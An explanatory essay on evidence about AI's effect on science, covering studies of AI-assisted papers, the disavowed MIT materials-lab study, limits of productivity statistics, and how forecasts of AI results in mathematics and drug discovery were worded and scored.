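The result for new phrases is harder to dismiss but less secure. Before any adjustment, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase (20.6% against 22.4%). The 5-point advantage appears only after Ding and colleagues adjust for factors such as field, year and the number of phrases in the abstract. The advantage is 10.2 points for papers that adapt an AI method to a new problem and 2.3 points for papers that use an existing tool. Some of the new phrases may just be names for new algorithms.

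The evidence therefore supports narrowing more strongly as a description of AI papers than as an effect of AI on science. AI can also have the opposite effect in a particular field, since Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2 moved basic research towards less-studied proteins. The overall pattern may also change as AI improves. Bazzichi and colleagues describe two theoretical papers by Gans in which weak or moderate AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them, and only very capable AI leads scientists to explore. Most of the AI in these datasets is of the weaker kind.

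The data are also going out of date fast. Mathematics was one of the two fields where Castro-Torres and colleagues did not find exponential growth in AI use up to 2024, but mathematicians have since adopted AI quickly.

### More papers, and fewer clues to their quality

Chatbots have changed how scientists write, including scientists who don't use AI in their research. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and used the differences in vocabulary to spot later abstracts that a chatbot had probably helped write. For each author with such an abstract, they compared output before and after the first one with the output of similar authors who had none.

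Authors who began using chatbots posted 36% more preprints in a repository covering mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in one for biology and 60% more in one for the social sciences. The gains ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Help with writing should matter most to people who work in a second language, so this pattern makes it more likely that the chatbots caused some of the increase.

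The exact figures are less reliable. A researcher who suddenly writes more papers could be mistaken for a new chatbot user, because each extra abstract is another chance for the detector to find signs of a chatbot. Kusumegi and colleagues recognise this problem and found an increase in output under every method they tried, though its size varied.

They also used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex language was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without a chatbot, but a lower chance for papers written with one. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

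This shows that sophisticated prose is no longer the weak sign of careful work it used to be, but not that chatbot-assisted papers are worse on average. Editors have more submissions to judge and one less quick way to sort them.

Fabricated references are more direct evidence of carelessness. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

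Castellacci and colleagues list five measures of research productivity. Papers per researcher, citations to AI-assisted work, and speed at writing and coding tasks have all improved. The other two, novelty and breakthroughs, show no similar gains. But the studies cited for those two date from 2011 to 2023, so they can hardly show whether current AI has produced more breakthroughs.

### The disavowed study of a materials laboratory

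None of these studies assigned AI to scientists at random, though for about six months economists thought another study had. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists at the materials laboratory of a large US company. The company had supposedly assigned teams at random to receive an AI tool in one of three waves, starting in May 2022, so that scientists with the tool could be compared with those still waiting for it.

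The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing bad suggestions. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, called this the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development.

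In May 2025, MIT disavowed the paper after a confidential review, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings. MIT cited privacy law in declining to disclose the review's outcome, so its statement doesn't explain what was wrong with the data.

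By then the paper had spread widely, though no journal had published it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service had both referred to it.

The paper is no longer evidence for or against its claims, which had seemed to settle several open questions. It followed AI's suggestions from the laboratory to patents and prototypes, which would have shown that later stages of research don't cancel the gains from faster discovery. It also reported that AI made the materials more novel, and that expert judgement became more valuable as AI took over generating ideas. Some of these claims may still turn out to be true, but the remaining studies provide much less evidence about what happens between a promising material and a product.

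### What output per hour can register

If AI were making the whole economy much more productive, output per hour should eventually rise faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years, even though AI had produced some of its most famous scientific results in the months before.

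National productivity growth is weak evidence about AI's contribution to science, partly because the sectors involved are small. If an industry that makes up 1% of the economy becomes 10% more productive, national productivity gets a one-time rise of about 0.1%. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI of all kinds will add 0.66% to productivity over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. If that is right, growth of 2.1% would have been about 2.03% without AI, a difference too small to detect in a figure that also reflects everything else in the economy.

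The nonfarm business figure also leaves out much of science, because it excludes government and most non-profit institutions, and therefore most universities. It does include companies' research, but statisticians value much of that research by what it costs because nobody buys the results. If AI lets a company's laboratory make twice as many discoveries on the same budget, the laboratory's recorded output barely changes.

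Google DeepMind charges nothing for its database of structures predicted by AlphaFold2, so it adds nothing directly to measured output, however much biologists would have paid for it. The database can raise measured productivity only indirectly, for example by helping a company develop a drug more cheaply.

Delay is the main obstacle to counting the gains from new drugs in national productivity. A drug in trials takes many hours of work and earns nothing from sales until a regulator approves it. Even then, productivity figures count the drug's sales rather than its effect on health, so a pill that keeps people out of hospital could reduce the measured output of hospitals.

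Adoption takes time too. Companies have to buy a tool, train people to use it and reorganise work around it, and output per hour may fall while they do. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model in which AI saves researchers time on some tasks but adds others, such as checking its output, so they may work more hours.

| AI result | Could it raise measured US output per hour? |
|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Hardly, unless someone bases a product on it |
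| AlphaFold2's free database | Only through cheaper research or new products |
| A drug in Phase 3 | Yes, if regulators approve it and companies sell it in the US |
| Better public weather forecasts | Yes, but in small amounts across farms, airlines and other users |

When a statistic shows no effect from AI, the effect may not have happened yet, or the statistic may be unable to detect it. The first explanation predicts that an effect will appear later, so it can be proved wrong. For example, delay may explain why Hill and Stein found no clear shift in early drug research after AlphaFold2. If the database they used still shows no shift in 2030, that explanation will be much less convincing.

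The second explanation, that the statistics leave out the benefit, needs support from a different measure. For a drug, that might be years of healthy life, and for a weather forecast, the damage people avoided. A proof may have no better measure than the judgement of mathematicians. Without some such measure, the explanation would excuse any result, including one with no benefit.

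## Forecasts of scientific results and how they turned out

Anyone who says an effect is missing because it is delayed is forecasting that it will appear later, and people can score a forecast only if they agreed beforehand what would count as right. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then asked experts for the probabilities of specific events so that he could compare their answers with what happened.

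People who forecast AI's effect on science often ask about discrete outputs, such as whether the FDA will have approved a particular drug by 2030, because anyone can look up the answer. They will probably still be arguing in 2031 about whether AI had transformed medicine by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel's 339 experts, who come from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and the rule for scoring yes-or-no questions:

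```
Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²
```

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives it 10% scores 0.81. Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they really believe.

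### How wording can decide the answer

The drawback of precise questions is that the answer can depend on details that have little to do with science. Before AI produced its proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, several groups had asked whether it would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their rules differed:

- The LEAP question covers problems that AI solved alone or substantially helped to solve. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, must first report a solution. For AI's help to count as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that its part was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI.
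- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a forecasting platform, requires the AI to have worked independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to have published the proof.
- A prediction market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, did not depend on the Clay Institute. It required only that mathematicians accept the solution and credit AI as the main solver.

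The Riemann proof could satisfy the first rule but probably not the second, because Alpöge steered Claude for months. The Navier–Stokes proof meets the second rule only if a journal publishes it and nobody at OpenAI supplied the key idea, and whether someone did is disputed. Either proof might have satisfied the third rule, but that market's deadline was June 2025.

The LEAP experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI would succeed by the end of 2027. That forecast will score 0.81 if the Clay Institute reports a solution by then, but 0.01 if the Institute doesn't report the same solution until 2028. A long wait is quite possible, because the Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years, and the only prize so far took more than seven. The LEAP question requires only a report of a solution, though, so the Institute could settle it before awarding a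 prize.

Wording can also mislead the people who report a forecast. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These aren't the same, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. Readers pointed out the error, and the Institute revised both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

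### Rewriting a question about AI drugs

"When will the first AI-discovered drug be approved?" is impossible to settle as it stands, because several drugs already have a claim to be first. A better version might be: "Will the FDA approve, by 31 December 2030, a new drug whose target or molecule a machine-learning model proposed?" It would need some rules:

- The FDA must never have approved the substance before, which excludes repurposed drugs.
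- Full and accelerated approvals count, but emergency authorisations don't.
- A peer-reviewed paper or a patent application, published before the approval, must show that the model picked out the target or generated the molecule. Ranking the hits from a laboratory screen isn't enough, and neither is physics-based simulation.
- In unclear cases, five drug-discovery scientists with no stake in the company decide by majority vote before the end of March 2031.

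Baricitinib doesn't meet the first rule. The Westlake COVID-19 drug doesn't qualify because its approval came from China's regulator and because AI only ranked and refined its molecules. The five scientists would decide whether zasocitinib qualifies. Rentosertib would qualify if the FDA approved it, but its Phase 3 trial is in China, so Chinese patients could be taking it in 2030 while the correct answer was still "no". To cover patients anywhere, the question would have to include approvals by other regulators.

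For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. They counted a drug as AI-discovered if its development relied on AI in ways that would probably have been impossible before 2023. On a strict reading, this definition excludes zasocitinib, which Nimbus identified in 2020, and probably rentosertib, which entered Phase 1 in early 2022.

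The background notes for the question also give an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the start of 2023 would reach the market in mid-2033. Under a strict reading of the definition, the figures for 2027 and 2030 should therefore be close to zero unless some drugs move much faster than average. The experts' median forecasts were 1.6% and 5%. Some experts evidently read the definition loosely, including one who assumed a "fairly broad sense" because the notes cited the Boston Consulting Group's count, which includes much older AI.

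### Forecasts by field

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, who replied in August and September 2025. Their median forecasts were:

| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of the sales of recently approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
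| Share of physics papers that engage with AI | not asked | 25% | not asked |
| Share of materials science and medical papers that do | not asked | 30% | not asked |

The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. The optimists pointed out that mathematics is easy to verify and that benchmark scores were rising fast. Many also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. The pessimists thought these problems needed new concepts that current kinds of AI could not produce. They also noted that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

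On drugs, optimists expected faster design and noted the high success rates in Phase 1. Pessimists replied that trials would take as long as before and that the advantage had disappeared in Phase 2. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so 1.6% of sales is roughly the sales of one or two average drugs, and a single blockbuster could make the forecast far too low. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected a 45% share by 2040, while the experts expected 25% and the public 15%.

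The forecasts for papers use a measure that depends on authors mentioning AI in their abstracts. In 2022, 2–3% of abstracts in these fields contained an AI keyword. Some panellists gave low forecasts because they expected AI to become so routine that authors would stop mentioning it. If that happens, the measure could miss much of the growth in AI use.

For *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended recent trends in computing power and benchmark scores instead of polling experts. The report covers software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. In weather, it judged that AI could already improve on traditional methods. Epoch AI's September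 2025 summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, adds that AI assistance should eventually make scientists 10–20% more productive at the tasks it helps with. That figure is based on experience with software engineers, and mathematicians or biologists may gain less.

The mathematics forecast was too cautious. Within 14 months, AI had gone from helping with proofs to finding and formalising them. Epoch AI's biology forecast has four years left. It is about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true even if AI produces no additional drugs.

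### The case for fast gains in biology, and the case for slow ones

The best-known case for fast gains is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after AI exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. That would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancer.

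Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time but thinks intelligence can get around much of the delay. In his view, a large part of biology's progress comes from a few broadly useful tools, such as gene editing, and the same few scientists often invent several of them. This suggests to him that talent is scarce and that much more of it would produce such tools at least ten times faster. He also argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. A drug with a large benefit needs a smaller trial, and regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year.

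The argument about trials is a good one for diseases where doctors can see a benefit quickly, but a drug that prevents dementia would still need years of follow-up. In Benjamin Jones's model, a roughly tenfold speed-up also requires AI to take over at least half of the research tasks that people now do. Amodei expects AI to direct laboratory work as well as desk work, which would help meet that condition, but the robots or people in the laboratory would still have to keep up.

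The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that gains from AI would come slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and the adoption of those products, and they expect the last two to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

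Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a sensible response to risk that better AI will not quickly remove.

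The rapid progress in mathematics does little to decide between Amodei's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's. Mathematicians can check a proof without patients, regulators or a new building, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every mathematical result of 2026 without changing their view of medicine. Both forecasts are also hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" is even vaguer than Amodei's 5 to 10 years, which begin only when sufficiently powerful AI exists. People could disagree for years about whether it does.

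### Most mathematics forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from a survey about 2025. Several of their results concern FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems that have known answers and typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve.

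| What people forecast | Scored by | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | It did, in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% (Todd's own) | 94% by September |
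| Year when AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem | Todd | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

The LEAP experts' median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI also passed that score more than three years early. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

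Todd gives two reasons for these misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that scores can grow in proportion to their level, so that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will then fall further behind, at least until the score nears its ceiling.

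The survey median of 40% for the end of 2025 shows that people could forecast this accurately. It was higher than Todd's forecast, which was made later and for a date a full year further on. Shorter-term questions also produced some correct cautious forecasts. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as "no", nine months before the score reached 94%. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, forecasters gave about 63% to "1 or fewer" by 1 May 2026, which was correct. But progress was so fast that these forecasts were soon badly out of date. A few months after the May deadline, AI was solving open problems by the hundred.

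Todd's review is not a random sample of predictions about science, because Todd chose the forecasts and the mathematical ones mostly concern what AI can do. The people who expected the fastest progress also overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. An older survey, in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, did better than the one that gave 2054. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the researchers' forecasts to have been about right.

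Some forecasts about mathematics are harder to score. In March 2025, Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Litt offered odds of three to one, which made sense only if he put AI's chances below 25%. By early 2026, he expected to lose. Litt judges the papers' quality, so the bet relies on the two trusting each other. A panel would be fairer between strangers, though its members might disagree about which papers were the best of 2025.

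In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI was proving theorems every week and the prediction looked wrong, but on closer inspection Cotra found the case more ambiguous (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Top journals can take more than a year to review a paper, so the outcome of a forecast about acceptance depends partly on how fast reviewers work.

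### Too few medical forecasts to compare

Very few forecasts about AI in biology and medicine have reached their deadlines. The drug company Roche asked the public how many of Insilico's AI-discovered drugs would have entered an FDA-registered Phase 3 trial by 30 September 2025. In Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates will Insilico* (2025), 101 forecasters together gave "zero" a 95% probability, and the answer was zero. The question was easy because it opened less than four months before the deadline and Insilico's leading drug had completed only a small Phase 2a trial.

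In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. That was much too early, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Of the ledger's five predictions settled so far, only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so this record doesn't show how accurate ordinary forecasters are.

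One easy success and one famous failure are too few to show whether medical forecasts have missed in the same direction as mathematical ones. The success can also be explained without forecasting skill, because drug trials take so long that anyone can rule out most approvals for the next few years by reading a list of current trials. Forecasters had no comparable list for mathematical proofs.

The next results won't help much in judging the forecasts either. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), but after two successful Phase 3 trials an approval would surprise few people. The first LEAP figure for drug sales covers 2027, which is too early to include most drugs that began with recent AI.

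A better test would be to ask forecasters now to predict the median time from first human trial to FDA approval for drugs approved in 2036. If Amodei is right that drugs that work dramatically well will be approved faster, and AI powerful enough to design them arrives soon, that time should fall far below the present average of 10.5 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that it will hardly change.
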